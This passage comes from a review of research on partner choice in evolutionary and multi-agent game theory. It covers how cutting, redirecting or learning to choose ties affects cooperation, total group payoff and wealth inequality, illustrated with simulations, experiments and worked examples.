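where ν = N(1 − q). For N = 100, the threshold is about 1.03 at q = 0.6 and 2.33 at q = 0.99. Copying more ties makes a cooperative network richer but also raises the benefit that cooperators need to survive in it. If q is too close to 1, defectors win, and the network stays well connected but poor.

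Stronger competition between agents can also lower the group's total payoff. Vural, Isakov and Mahadevan (2015), in *The Organization and Control of an Evolving Interdependent Population*, simulated 200 agents connected by one-way ties, in which the giver loses c and the receiver gains b. Each tie therefore adds b − c to the total. In every generation, copies of the r agents with the highest payoffs replace the r agents with the lowest, and mutation adds or removes about 20 ties. With b/c = 1.01, raising r from 2 to 9 reduced the number of ties and therefore the total. At r = 9, agents who took more than they gave spread so fast that cooperation collapsed, and it could recover only through new mutations.

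Above about r = 10, the pattern reversed. Agents formed groups whose members gave to other groups but not to their own, and the total rose above its level under weak selection. Vural and colleagues also found that making 2% of the agents sufficiently selfish could destroy a cooperative population as effectively as making 98% of them so. A tie to a defector may therefore add b − c to the group's total payoff now but lower that total later if the defector's behaviour spreads.

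Punishment has a similar problem. In *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare*, Han, Duong and Perc (2024) compared agents who pay 1 to fine a defector with agents who pay 1 to reward a cooperator. All 50 agents play one another, with T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1. A fine of 5 lowers the total payoff by 6, including what the punisher pays, whereas cutting the tie would lower it by only 1. Punishment usually produced more cooperation than rewards did, but rewards led to a higher total in most cases. Larger fines usually lowered the total.

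Han and colleagues also had an outside institution pay for rewards and fines, and subtracted its spending from the group's total payoff. When each unit of reward cost the institution about 1.4 units, this net payoff was highest with about half of the population cooperating. When each unit of fines cost it only a third of a unit, the net payoff was highest at about 80% cooperation. Stronger incentives would have brought cooperation close to 100% but left the group worse off.

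According to *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026), most models of outside intervention leave out this measure of the total. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) cites work in which populations with similar levels of cooperation had very different totals once costs were included. None of these populations can choose partners, but the same question of what an extra cooperator costs applies to them.

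### Redirecting help on fixed networks

Agents can also respond to defectors without cutting ties. Simulations on a fixed network, where nobody can leave, can show how the success of cooperators and defectors relates to the group's total resources, but not how that total changes when agents cut ties.

Szolnoki and Chen (2020), in *Blocking defector invasion by focusing on the most successful partner*, study a public goods game on a square grid. Each agent belongs to five overlapping groups of five, one centred on itself and one on each of its four neighbours. Normally, a cooperator contributes 1 to each group. The game multiplies each group's pot by r and divides it equally among the five members, including any defectors. In the new version, a cooperator still contributes 1 to its own group but puts the other 4 into the group centred on the neighbour with the highest payoff, whether or not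 that neighbour cooperates.

At r = 3, everyone ends up defecting in the usual version, but cooperators who concentrate their contributions take over the whole grid. They also displace cooperators who spread their contributions evenly. The results were similar on a random network where every agent had four neighbours.

When cooperators invest in better-paid neighbours, both sides of a border between cooperators and defectors become poorer, but the defectors lose more. On a straight border with r = 3 and evenly spread contributions, a cooperator earns 5.8 and the defector facing it earns 4.2. Defectors still win in this case because borders don't stay straight, and a defector surrounded by cooperators earns 12, while a cooperator surrounded by cooperators earns 10. If the cooperators at the border instead invest in better-paid neighbours behind them, and each of those neighbours attracts three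 contributors, the cooperator at the border earns 4.6 and the defector only 0.6.

Szolnoki and Chen report the share of cooperators but not the total payoff, which can be calculated from the rules. Each cooperator contributes 5, which the game turns into 5r, so the total is 5(r − 1) times the number of cooperators, whichever groups they choose. In this model, the group therefore gets richer exactly when cooperators replace defectors. A cooperator that redirects its help moves payoff from a defector to someone else, whereas one that cuts a tie can reduce the total.

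Beating defectors and making the group richer are again separate outcomes when the rivals include agents who fight. In *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025), 10,000 agents on a fixed grid accumulate resources and lose 10% of them every round. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A defector earns between 1 and 2 from a cooperator, who earns nothing, and two defectors earn nothing. "Fighters" instead stake part of their resources against each neighbour, and the winner takes the loser's stake. Staking more raises an agent's chance of winning, but in the main simulations, staking four times as much as the opponent raises it only to 65%.

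Fights only move resources between agents, so all new wealth depends on cooperators. If everyone cooperates, each agent earns 4 per round, and its resources level off at 36, where the 10% loss equals the gain. Without cooperators, the group loses more than 99% of its resources within 50 rounds. De Miguel-Arribas and colleagues call this a "dead economy" and found that it arose when the temptation to defect was high.

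When the temptation was only 1.1, defectors died out whatever share of their resources agents staked on fights. If agents staked less than about 40%, the fighters died out too, and the group reached the maximum of 36 per agent. If they staked about 80%, fighters made up more than 40% of the population. Since each cooperator earns at most 4 per round from other cooperators, total wealth must then have been below 60% of the maximum, even though the defectors were gone.

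Fighters were probably good for the group when the temptation to defect was 1.7. At that level, defectors dominated if agents staked little, but with higher stakes cooperators and fighters together displaced them, which left more cooperators to create wealth.

In *Individual wealth-based selection supports cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2016), agents need a minimum amount of wealth to take part. Defectors do well at first, then fall below the minimum and drop out. Cooperators near them also drop out, which protects the remaining cooperators because defectors can no longer reach anyone worth exploiting. The final population has no defectors, but some of its cooperators are too poor to take part and so presumably contribute nothing.

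If agents can invest what they have accumulated, the advantage of cooperating can grow over time. In *How Wealth Accumulation Can Promote Cooperation*, Chadefaux and Helbing (2010) found that cooperation then survived under a much wider range of conditions, and that cooperators did better than defectors. In *Discontinuous Wealth-Gradient Transition Driving Cooperation*, Lee, Jeong and Lee (2026) extend Chadefaux and Helbing's model, in which the stakes of each game depend on the poorer player's wealth.

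In simulations with 4,000 agents on a ring, all starting with a wealth of 1, cooperators could win when the cost of cooperating was up to 0.695 times the benefit, compared with 0.5 when stakes didn't depend on wealth. At a ratio of 0.68, cooperators first declined in number and later took over. The wealth of cooperators far from any defector grew by about 2.6% per step, doubling roughly every 27 steps, while defectors far from any cooperator still had 1. The group could therefore get richer even while the number of cooperators was falling.

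### When defectors steal

All of this assumes that T + S is positive, so that exploitation creates payoff for the group as well as transferring it, whereas theft only transfers it. The review *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation* (Requejo-Martínez, 2013) distinguishes free-riders, who give no help, from parasites, who harm others, and treats the contest between the two as a separate Prisoner's Dilemma.

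Requejo and Camacho (2012), in *Coexistence of cooperators and defectors in well mixed populations*, study a dilemma of this kind in which agents meet at random and can't choose partners. The environment supplies resources at a constant total rate, E_T. An agent splits into two when it holds more than 1,000 units, and agents die at random at rate f. Cooperators don't steal. A defector spends E_c to take E_r from its partner, or everything the partner has if that is less. Two cooperators neither gain nor lose when they meet, but a defector's theft from a cooperator lowers their combined resources by E_c, so keeping the two apart would help the group.

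Adding their equations for the two types shows how much the group loses. If E is the total stock of resources, N_D the number of defectors and p the share of defectors who can afford to steal, then

dE/dt = E_T − fE − p E_c N_D.

The stock therefore settles at (E_T − p E_c N_D) / f, which is lower the more defectors there are.

Defectors don't necessarily take over, though. The more of them there are, the less the cooperators have left to steal. When deaths are rare, the two types can live side by side once the average theft brings in only E_c, which is what it cost. Requejo and Camacho estimate the share of cooperators at this point as

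E_c / (E_r − E_r²/2,000).

For example, if stealing uses up 200 units of resource and can bring in up to 500, about 53% of agents cooperate. Defectors then gain nothing from theft on average, but they keep stealing because the model doesn't let agents change their behaviour, so the group keeps losing the resources spent on theft. Limited resources stop defectors from taking over but don't eliminate them. *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (2013) describes a simpler model that works in the same way. Its agents hold either one unit or none, so attacking an agent with nothing brings no reward.

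Something similar happens among self-replicating computer programs in *Tapes Together Strong* (2026). A program can steal energy from its partner, but part of it may be lost in the transfer. Thieves stayed a minority at every size of theft, and they did much worse when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16. Draining the partner slows the pair, which makes fatal copying errors more likely for the thief too.

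### When replacing a partner is easy

Partner choice raises the group's total payoff most when agents replace every partner they drop. In the simulations by Santos and colleagues, an agent that dropped a partner got another immediately, so the network always had about 15,000 ties. With T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, the total payoff was about 15,000 per round at the start, when half the agents cooperated, and 30,000 once cooperators had taken over. The cooperators then earned more than they had at the start, and no defectors remained to earn more than them.

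The results of Graser and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their agents also find a new partner before the next round, so they lose no time by leaving. Because the model uses the cost-and-benefit version of the game and everyone always plays in pairs, the total payoff is proportional to the rate of cooperation. The option to leave never lowered cooperation in their simulations, so it never lowered the total payoff either.

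The group became richer even though cooperators often begin a partnership with rounds of mutual defection. If a pair survives each round with probability 0.8, a partnership lasts five rounds on average, so one round of mutual defection per partnership loses the population a fifth of what it could earn. The average rise in cooperation more than made up for this loss.

Easy replacement doesn't guarantee a good result, however. Ashlock and colleagues found that, when agents could choose and refuse partners, average payoffs tended to gather in a few separate ranges, so populations can settle at quite different totals. *Why cooperation is not running away* (Geoffroy, Baumard and André, 2019) shows that if agents lose nothing by changing partners, they may outbid each other until cooperating takes as much from them as it gives. Suppose that investing x gives the partner x and reduces the investor's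 own payoff by x²/2. Two partners who both invest 1 earn 0.5 each, which is the most they can both get. If competition pushes both to invest 2, they cooperate twice as much but earn nothing.

Geoffroy and colleagues also found a way to avoid this problem. If agents can adjust how choosy they are to how much they themselves invest, they compete to form the best partnerships rather than to give the most. As the cost of changing partners approaches zero, investment approaches the level that is best for the group.

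Partner choice may still reduce some kinds of help. An agent that depends on its partner has a reason to keep it alive and well, even when nobody is watching. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (2025) shows that this reason gets weaker when the agent can easily find someone else. The models in this section include only moves in the game, so they would leave out such a loss.

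## Why do some cooperators end up much richer than others?

When cooperators take over a whole population, as they did in the simulations by Santos and colleagues, there is no longer a payoff gap between cooperators and defectors. Payoffs among the cooperators can still be very unequal if a model sums them over ties, because a cooperator with ten cooperating partners earns five times as much as one with two.

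### A Gini coefficient of 0.31 without defectors

Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, calculated how much inequality remains when everybody cooperates. Their agents share pots instead of playing in pairs. Each agent is at the centre of one pot, which it shares with its partners, so an agent with d ties belongs to d + 1 pots. Cooperators pay into all their pots, the contents grow up to a cap, and the members divide them. The calculation assumes equal division. If everyone cooperates, every pot reaches its cap of 50 units per member, so an agent receives 50(d + 1) per round. Its contributions and running costs also rise with its ties and its wealth, and its wealth settles at about

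88.3 (d + 1) + 1.7.

An agent with two ties ends up with about 267 units, and one with 19 ties with about 1,767.

Inequality in wealth is therefore almost the same as inequality in d + 1, which depends only on the network. Oin and colleagues used a scale-free network, which grows one agent at a time. Each newcomer makes two ties, preferably to agents who already have many. In a large network of this kind, the share of agents with k ties is

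12 / (k(k + 1)(k + 2)).

Half of all agents have two ties, a fifth have three, and about 5% have ten or more. The Gini coefficient of d + 1, where d is an agent's number of ties, is then 24 − 12π²/5, or about 0.313. The constant 1.7, which is the same for everyone, lowers it to 0.312. Agents with two ties own 30% of the wealth, and the 5% with at least ten ties own 23%.

In the pairwise games of the earlier sections, agents have no pot of their own, so their payoffs would be proportional to d instead of d + 1, and the same network would give a Gini coefficient of 0.39. A flat charge per tie wouldn't change the coefficient as long as ties between cooperators stayed profitable, because it would lower every payoff by the same proportion.

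The 0.31 applies to very large networks. In simulations with 50 agents, where hubs can't grow as large, it was 0.28. It was 0.21 on random networks and only 0.05 on networks where nearly everyone had about four ties.

Equal division within each pot can't remove this inequality, because agents who belong to more pots collect more shares. It also gives agents little reason to contribute. When Oin and colleagues let agents copy each other's strategies, cooperation collapsed under equal division. Division in proportion to contributions kept about half of the agents cooperating, but the Gini coefficient rose to about 0.65, partly because some agents became too poor to cooperate. Oin and colleagues then trained a neural network to divide the pots and derived from it a simpler rule based on local wealth and the central agent's number of ties. Nearly everyone cooperated under this rule, and the Gini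 coefficient was 0.28, the same as with enforced cooperation and equal division. Reducing it much further would probably require giving well-connected members smaller shares than others.

### How cooperators collect ties

The rule that builds a scale-free network is a simple case of cumulative advantage. Agents with more ties attract more new ones, so those who join early stay ahead. In a network that has grown to 10,000 agents, the hundredth agent to join has about 20 ties on average and the latest arrivals have two, even if they all behave identically.

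Partner choice can also make some cooperators much richer than others. If everyone cooperates and each agent's payoffs are summed across its ties, the agents with the most ties are the richest, so agents who prefer rich partners also prefer well-connected ones. In the model by Cavaliere and colleagues, for example, newcomers are more likely to connect to agents with high payoffs.

Some cooperators can end up much richer than others even when agents don't see payoffs. Under the rule that Santos and colleagues use, a cooperator that drops a defector redirects the tie to a random neighbour of that defector. An agent with 20 ties has ten times as many neighbours as one with two, so it is about ten times as likely to receive the redirected tie. If it is a cooperator, neither side has a reason to cut the new tie. Rules that pick a random member of the population don't favour well-connected agents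 in this way.

Small early differences can therefore grow. Cooperators who happen to start among other cooperators are more likely to survive the first rounds and are then available when others look for new partners. The leaders in the model by Eguíluz and colleagues are well-connected cooperators like these.

How much richer cooperators with many ties become depends on how much those ties reduce their payoffs. In the example based on the model by Hanaki and colleagues, k ties lower an agent's payoff by 0.05k². A cooperator with five cooperating partners earns 3.75 and one with ten earns 5, so doubling the number of ties raises the payoff by only a third.

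Cooperators can also become unequal when they all have the same number of ties. In the model by Lee and colleagues, where wealthier pairs play for higher stakes, agents who always cooperate get rich fastest. Agents who have switched strategy are poorer the further they are from this group. Over time, the wealth distribution approaches one in which as many agents have wealth between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, or between 4 and 8. If that pattern held exactly from 1 to 1,000, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.71.

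### Equal investments and unequal returns

In most of these models, a cooperator with more ties also gives more, because it contributes to each partner, so it arguably deserves its higher income. *Patterns of cooperation* (Do, Rudolf and Gross, 2009) describes a model in which agents invest the same total and still receive very different benefits.

Each agent i decides how much to invest in a collaboration with every other agent j, and can change each amount separately. If e_ij is what i invests in its collaboration with j, the payoff of agent i is

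Σⱼ B(e_ij + e_ji) − C(Σⱼ e_ij).

Both partners receive the benefit B, which depends on their combined investment. B rises slowly at first, then steeply, and finally levels off. The cost C depends on an agent's total investment and rises faster and faster, as it does for someone running out of time. An agent gains from its own investment, and one without partners always does better by starting a collaboration, so this is not a Prisoner's Dilemma. Agents start nearly identical and keep adjusting their investments in whatever direction raises their own payoff.

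Agents end up investing nothing in most collaborations, and the remaining ones form a network. An agent stops adjusting its investment in a tie when one more unit would add as much benefit as cost. The added benefit is the same for both partners, so the added cost must be too. Because this cost rises with an agent's total investment, both partners must be investing the same total. The same reasoning applies to their other partners, so everyone in a group connected by ties in which both sides invest has the same total investment. Almost always, every tie in such a group also yields the same benefit.

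An agent's benefits are therefore proportional to its number of ties, while its costs are the same as everyone else's. Suppose three agents form a chain and each invests 1 in total. The agents at the ends each put 1 into their only tie, and the middle agent puts 0.5 into each of its two ties. The middle agent makes only a third of the investment in each tie but benefits from both. If a tie is worth 3 to each partner and investing 1 costs 2, the middle agent earns 4 and the others earn 1 each.

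The middle agent can spread its investment thinly because its partners have nowhere else to invest. In larger networks, investment flows towards well-connected agents for the same reason. Sometimes one partner stops investing in a tie while the other continues. Up to half of all ties can be one-sided in this way, depending on the average number of ties. An agent may thus behave like a defector towards some partners while investing as much overall as anyone else. Correspondence can't explain the differences in payoff, because total investment is the same for every agent.

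Do and colleagues attribute the inequality to ties coming in whole numbers. If a population of 100 needs 130 ties to reach its highest total payoff, an equal split would give each agent 2.6 ties, so some must have more than others. This produces only moderate differences. The number of ties per agent varied less than in a random network with the same average, so here partner choice left agents more equal than chance would have.

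That changes when an agent's cost of investing falls as its total benefits rise, as in the model in *Coordination, Differentiation and Fairness in a Population of Cooperating Agents* (Do, Rudolf and Gross, 2012). Well-connected agents then invest more than others. They contribute more to their existing ties, so the middle agent in a chain of three now contributes more than a third to each, and one-sided ties disappeared from the simulations. They also form new ties, which made the number of ties per agent much more unequal. Individual partnerships were therefore fairer, but payoffs across the population were less equal.

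### When agents start out unequal

In these models, everyone starts with the same resources and abilities. In *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality*, Stallen, Snijder and colleagues (2023) studied what partner choice does when people start out unequal. They had 336 people play in groups of eight for 24 rounds. In each round, participants played in pairs, and each decided how much of their endowment to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied each person's contribution by that person's productivity, then divided the pot equally between the two.

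Participants received 75 or 25 units per round and had a productivity of 1.7 or 1.3. Every group had two people of each of the four resulting types. In half of the groups, a computer assigned partners so that everyone met each type equally often. In the other half, participants ranked the four types before each round, and the computer paired people with their highest-ranked type that would also accept them. They could see a partner's type but not how that person had behaved before.

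The table shows what each type would earn per round if everyone contributed everything.

| Type | Adds to partner's payoff | Earns with partners of all types equally often | Earns with partners of its own type only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 units, productivity 1.7 | 63.75 | 101.25 | 127.50 |
| 75 units, productivity 1.3 | 48.75 | 86.25 | 97.50 |
| 25 units, productivity 1.7 | 21.25 | 58.75 | 42.50 |
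| 25 units, productivity 1.3 | 16.25 | 53.75 | 32.50 |

The group's total is 600 per round in both cases, because a contribution produces the same amount whoever the partner is. Who pairs with whom only affects each person's share of that total. If every type pairs only with its own type, the Gini coefficient doubles from 0.14 to 0.28.

In the experiment, 65% of first choices were for the rich and productive type. People of this type played with each other in 73% of rounds, and their pairings lasted 9.7 rounds on average. The poor and unproductive ranked their own type first in only 17% of rounds, but they played with each other in 67% because the other types didn't want them as partners.

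The Gini coefficient was 0.25 for the starting endowments, and after 24 rounds it was 0.24 with assigned partners and 0.44 with chosen ones. The rich and productive quarter received 34% of the earnings with assigned partners and 52% with chosen ones, while the poor and unproductive quarter received 20% and 9%. Stallen and colleagues found no detectable difference in total earnings, so the poor and unproductive quarter also earned less in absolute terms when partners were chosen.

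Calculated from the shares of the four types alone, the Gini coefficient is about 0.13 for assigned partners and 0.33 for chosen ones. The reported figures therefore probably also include differences between people of the same type, who all started with the same endowment. If so, assigning partners reduced the inequality between types by about half, which comparing 0.25 with 0.24 does not show. The 0.33 is higher than the 0.28 in the calculation, probably because people put a larger share of their endowment into the pot they shared with the most attractive partners (71%) than into the one they shared with the least attractive (51%).

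This experiment shows a limit of the standard argument for partner choice. A defector whom others avoid can start cooperating, but a poor participant can't become rich by contributing everything. *Decision-makers self-servingly navigate the equality-efficiency trade-off of free partner choice* (Snijder, Stallen and Gross, 2024) followed up with 500 participants. According to a summary from the University of Zurich, outsiders with nothing at stake tended to force unequal people to pair up, even at some loss of efficiency. Those with something at stake preferred whichever restrictions on partner choice benefited themselves.

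In *Inequality and cooperation in social networks* (2022), Melamed, Simpson and colleagues studied wealth in networks, where people can have several partners at once. They placed 1,080 people in 40 networks, and each person started with about four ties. In each of 19 rounds, participants chose one amount, up to 50 units, to give to every partner. Every three rounds, they could cut one tie and propose a new one, which formed only if the other person accepted. They could see potential partners' wealth and recent giving.

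In half of the networks, partners received double what a participant gave. In the other half, they received more if the giver was wealthier, so a rich cooperator was worth more as a partner than a poor one. People gave more to wealthier partners in these networks and less to them in the others. People looking for a new partner preferred wealthy ones in both kinds of network, but more than twice as strongly when wealth made partners more valuable. As a result, rich participants lost fewer ties, and ties became more concentrated.

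However, payoff inequality rose only a little. The final Gini coefficient was 0.016 higher when wealthy cooperators were worth more (p = 0.08), after adjusting for the extra money that this rule put into the network. This is weak evidence of an effect, though participants had only six chances to change ties. Melamed and colleagues also suspect that the effect would have been larger if participants could have given different amounts to different partners, as they could in the experiment by Stallen and colleagues. The results may also differ because a rich person in Stallen and colleagues' experiment could have only one partner at a time, while a rich person in a network benefits several people at once.

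The effect on exclusion was clearer. Overall, 15.5% of participants lost all their ties. The risk was highest in networks where people started out unequal and wealthy cooperators were worth more, even though people there cooperated more.

### When powerful agents are bad partners

Partner choice has the opposite effect in *Avoiding the Bullies* (Foley, Smead and colleagues, 2021), which simulates 20 agents competing over resources in a hawk–dove game. Each player either fights (hawk) or gives way (dove). In the main simulations, when a hawk meets a dove, the hawk earns 1 and the dove earns 0.4, while two doves earn 0.6 each. When two hawks meet, the higher-ranked one earns an amount f and the other earns nothing. Each round, every agent visits one other agent and may receive any number of visitors. Agents learn from their payoffs whom to visit, and they learn separately how to behave as visitor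 and as host.

If agents visit each other at random and f is above 0.4, the highest-ranked agents do best by always fighting, because they earn more by winning than by giving way. Payoff inequality is greatest at high values of f, where the top half of the ranking always fights and the bottom half always gives way.

When agents can choose whom to visit, they learn to avoid hosts who fight and outrank them. A high-ranked host that fights then earns 1 per round from its own visit but gets almost no visitors. A low-ranked host that gives way also earns 1 from its own visit, plus 0.4 from each visitor who fights, so with five such visitors it earns 3. Inequality is lower than with random visits, and low-ranked agents now earn more than high-ranked ones.

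Foley and colleagues then let ranks depend on accumulated payoffs. A host with many visitors became rich, rose in rank and learned that it now did better by fighting. Its visitors left, its earnings fell behind and it dropped in rank. It then learned to give way again, and the visitors returned. All agents went through this cycle and spent about the same time at each rank, so in the long run they all earned the same.

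An advantage attracts partners in the two experiments but drives them away in the hawk–dove game, and this difference matters more than whether power depends on past earnings. People and agents choose the partners who benefit them most. A rich participant in the experiments has more to give, so success brings more partners and increases the advantage, whereas a powerful agent in the hawk–dove game can take more, so it loses partners and its advantage shrinks. Linking rank to earnings then removes the inequality that remains in the game, because it moves the isolated bullies back down the ranking. That link can't be the whole explanation, because when Melamed and colleagues made wealthy cooperators more valuable, an agent's value to its partners also depended on accumulated wealth, and inequality rose slightly. If accumulated payoffs made an agent a more generous host instead of a stronger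 fighter, the same link would presumably keep the richest agents ahead.

The cycles also require exploited agents to earn something. A host that gives way can climb the ranking only because it earns 0.4 from each visitor who fights. When Foley and colleagues subtracted enough from each encounter to remove that gain when calculating ranks, the cycles vanished and many ranks drifted at random. A negative S or a charge per tie could have the same effect in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

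Payoffs can be equal in the long run but unequal at any given time, since popular hosts always earn more than isolated bullies. The cycles get longer when agents are slow to change whom they visit. With f = 0.4 and ties that adjusted at a hundredth of the usual speed, a quarter of simulations had cycles longer than the full million rounds. Foley and colleagues suggest this could explain why the rich often keep getting richer in practice, even though people are free to change partners.

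## What happens when the agents learn whom to choose?

In most of the models so far, agents follow fixed rules for choosing partners and change strategy, if at all, by copying agents who earn more. An agent trained by reinforcement learning starts without a strategy and doesn't need to know what others earn. It tries actions, estimates from its own payoffs how much each one earns in the long run, and usually takes the one with the highest estimate, sometimes acting at random in case another action works better. Such an agent can gain from picking cooperators whether it cooperates with them or exploits them.

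### From defection to retaliation

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained 20 selfish agents both to choose partners and to play the Prisoner's Dilemma. In every round, each agent picks another to play one game with, and the chosen agent can't refuse. Each agent therefore plays one game with the partner it picks and one more for every agent that picks it. The payoffs are T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

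Each agent has one neural network for picking partners and another for playing. The first receives everyone's last move, and the second receives only the opponent's. An agent can therefore play in four ways: always cooperate, always defect, copy the opponent's last move (tit-for-tat), or do the opposite of it.

When pairs formed at random, the agents learned to defect and kept defecting. When they could choose their partners, they went through four phases. For about the first 2,500 episodes they mostly defected, because they hadn't yet learned to choose well and so a good record brought no benefit. They then learned to pick agents who had just cooperated, and defected against them. Exploitation rose steeply, and cooperators, although very popular as partners, earned about the same as everyone else.

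Around episode 5,000, the exploited agents began to retaliate. Tit-for-tat spread, and by episode 10,000 mutual cooperation was more common than exploitation. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation and most agents played tit-for-tat.

Retaliation ends the second phase because it lowers what defectors earn. A habitual defector who picks an agent that has just cooperated earns 4 if that agent always cooperates, but 1 if it plays tit-for-tat. If a share t of the candidates play tit-for-tat and the rest always cooperate, the defector earns 4 − 3t on average, while a cooperator picking from the same candidates earns 3. Defecting therefore earns less than cooperating once t exceeds a third, even without counting the extra games that cooperators get because they are chosen more often.

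Payoffs were most unequal in the third phase. In the run that Anastassacos and colleagues examined in detail, agents who always cooperated earned the most and those who always defected earned the least on average, though one defector was among the most successful agents. Agents playing tit-for-tat earned less than unconditional cooperators because retaliating made them look like defectors in the next round. A retaliator earns 1 from an exploiter instead of 0, but it misses a payoff of 3 each time a cooperator then passes it over.

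Unconditional cooperators benefit when others retaliate, without giving up any payoff to retaliate themselves. The most common strategy did not earn the highest payoff, but cooperation depended on it. Cooperation also depended on how often agents acted at random. More random actions moved the agents through the four phases faster but left less cooperation at the end. If agents acted at random too rarely, they did not reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes.

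Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, point out that when agents are shown only the last move, a defector could cooperate now and then to attract partners and then exploit them. The agents here could hardly learn to do this deliberately, because the network that chooses their moves doesn't take the agent's own record as input. The closest strategy available to them is the reverse of tit-for-tat, which cooperates with defectors and defects on cooperators, and they gave it up early. Agents that could see their own record might do better at it, but they would gain only 1 by defecting on a cooperator and lose 3 for every cooperator who stays away in the next round.

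Dasgupta and Musolesi also let learners punish each other. Populations that could punish both their own partners and third parties cooperated the most and reached that level fastest, but populations that could punish only their own partners earned significantly more in total. Han and colleagues found a similar pattern without learning, where the rule that produced the most cooperation often wasn't the one that made the group richest.

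### Longer records and known identities

In the simulations of agents with fixed rules, better information usually helped cooperators, but agents that learn can also use it to find victims. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, trained 32 agents that could each pick any of the other 31 in every round. They varied whether agents saw a candidate's last 1, 5 or 10 moves, and whether they could also see who the candidate was. They ran each of the six combinations for 200,000 rounds with 20 random seeds.

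A cooperator's partner gains five times what the cooperator gives up. Son and colleagues then shift and rescale the payoffs to T = 0.3, R = 0.2, P = −0.2 and S = −0.3. An agent can therefore lose by being picked, which was impossible with the payoffs of Anastassacos and colleagues.

Without identities, the length of the record made no significant difference to the final level of mutual cooperation, but it did change how long the agents took to reach it. With one visible move, mutual cooperation spread within about 50,000 rounds and stayed. With five or ten, it rose, fell as exploitation spread, gave way to mutual defection, and then recovered, peaking at around 100,000 rounds.

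Son and colleagues explain the delay by what defectors can learn from an agent's record. One cooperative move shows only that the agent probably isn't a habitual defector, so a defector can't tell whether it always cooperates or retaliates against defection. Over ten moves, a retaliator has probably met a defector and defected on it, so its record contains defections, while an unconditional cooperator's record contains almost none. Defectors can then choose unconditional cooperators over retaliators, and move on to another if a victim starts to retaliate.

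A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are equal numbers of unconditional cooperators and retaliators, a fifth of a retaliator's opponents have just defected, and every agent makes a random move 5% of the time. The table shows what happens when an agent picks a partner with a clean record.

| Moves visible | Chance that the pick always cooperates | Defector's average payoff | Cooperator's payoff |
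|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.25 | 0.20 |

With ten visible moves, defecting at first earns more than cooperating, even though half of the agents with cooperative habits are ready to retaliate. Defectors lose this advantage once enough of the unconditional cooperators also learn to retaliate, so the longer record delays cooperation but doesn't prevent it.

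Cooperation suffered more when agents could see who their opponent was but only its last move. The share of games with mutual cooperation rose to about 0.4, then fell to 0.2 and kept declining slowly, averaging below 0.3 over the final 100 rounds. When agents could see the last five or ten moves, the average was above 0.5 and no longer clearly different from the results without identities.

An agent that knows its opponents can treat each of them differently, but it has to learn how. With one visible move and no identities, the network that plays has to learn how to respond to two situations. With identities it has to learn 62, two for each of 31 opponents. Cooperators have more to learn than defectors. Hardly anyone picks a defector, so a defector mostly plays the one game it chose and only has to learn that defecting on its victim works. A popular cooperator plays everyone who picks it,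 so if ten defectors pick it, it has to learn to retaliate against ten opponents, while each defector has to learn about one.

Longer records reduce this problem because agents can rely on what an opponent has done instead of who it is, and so apply what they learn from one defector to the next. Recognising individuals isn't harmful in itself. The agents of Abián and colleagues remember each partner, and the willing cooperators among them could do well. But those agents start with a rule for responding to bad partners, whereas the agents of Son and colleagues have to learn one for each opponent.

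Son and colleagues used Gini coefficients to measure inequality in how often agents played, took part in mutual cooperation and were exploited by others, but not in their payoffs. Giving agents identities increased inequality in all three measures. When agents had identities, longer records reduced it. Without identities, inequality in all three reached its lowest point later when agents saw five or ten moves than when they saw one.

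These coefficients don't show who was richer, because popularity can raise or lower an agent's earnings. Suppose a cooperator picks another cooperator and five defectors pick it. With the payoffs of Son and colleagues, it earns 0.2 − 1.5 = −1.3 and each defector earns 0.3. With those of Anastassacos and colleagues, it earns 3 and each defector earns 4. The most popular agent is far poorer than the agents exploiting it in the first case and slightly poorer in the second. If the five who picked it were cooperators instead, it would be the richest in both cases.

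Choosing partners also helps learners by narrowing the range of opponents they meet. Son and colleagues show this with agents who play random neighbours on a fixed network. Against a single tit-for-tat opponent, with future payoffs discounted by 1% per round, always cooperating is worth 20, always defecting −19.5 and alternating between the two 0.15. An agent with many neighbours rarely meets the same opponent twice in a row, which is much like discounting the future more heavily. When the discount reaches 80% per round, the three values are equal, and beyond that defecting is best. In the simulations, denser networks usually ended in more mutual defection. Among networks with the same number of ties, those with shorter paths between agents also usually ended in more mutual defection, probably because defection spread through them faster.

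### Learning whether to stay

Picking anyone in the population is a strong form of partner choice. In *Learning Partner Selection Rules that Sustain Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Leung and Turrini, 2024), agents can only stay with their current partner or leave for a random one, and they see only their current partner's last move. Twenty agents play 20 rounds per episode, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

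These agents too began by learning to defect, for about 500 episodes, and cooperation later took over. They learned tit-for-tat, and also to leave partners who defected and stay with those who cooperated, a rule that earlier models had imposed. This is a one-sided version of out-for-tat, because an agent who has just defected will still stay with a cooperator. If both partners follow it, they stay together only after mutual cooperation. Some agents learned to stay even with partners who defected, although this lowered their own payoff. Agents therefore don't need to search for good partners in order to cooperate, as long as they can learn when to keep one.

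Russell and colleagues worked out mathematically why some rules for staying with a partner make learners cooperate. Each of their agents has a single probability of cooperating, which it uses against everyone. After an episode of several rounds, it adjusts this probability in the direction associated with higher payoffs, a method called policy gradient. The agents learn only how to play, and the researchers impose one of the four stay-or-switch rules on them.

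Suppose an episode has two rounds. An agent loses c each time it cooperates, so cooperating benefits the agent only if it leads to a better partner in the second round. Let μ and V be the mean and variance of the probability of cooperating across agents in the population.

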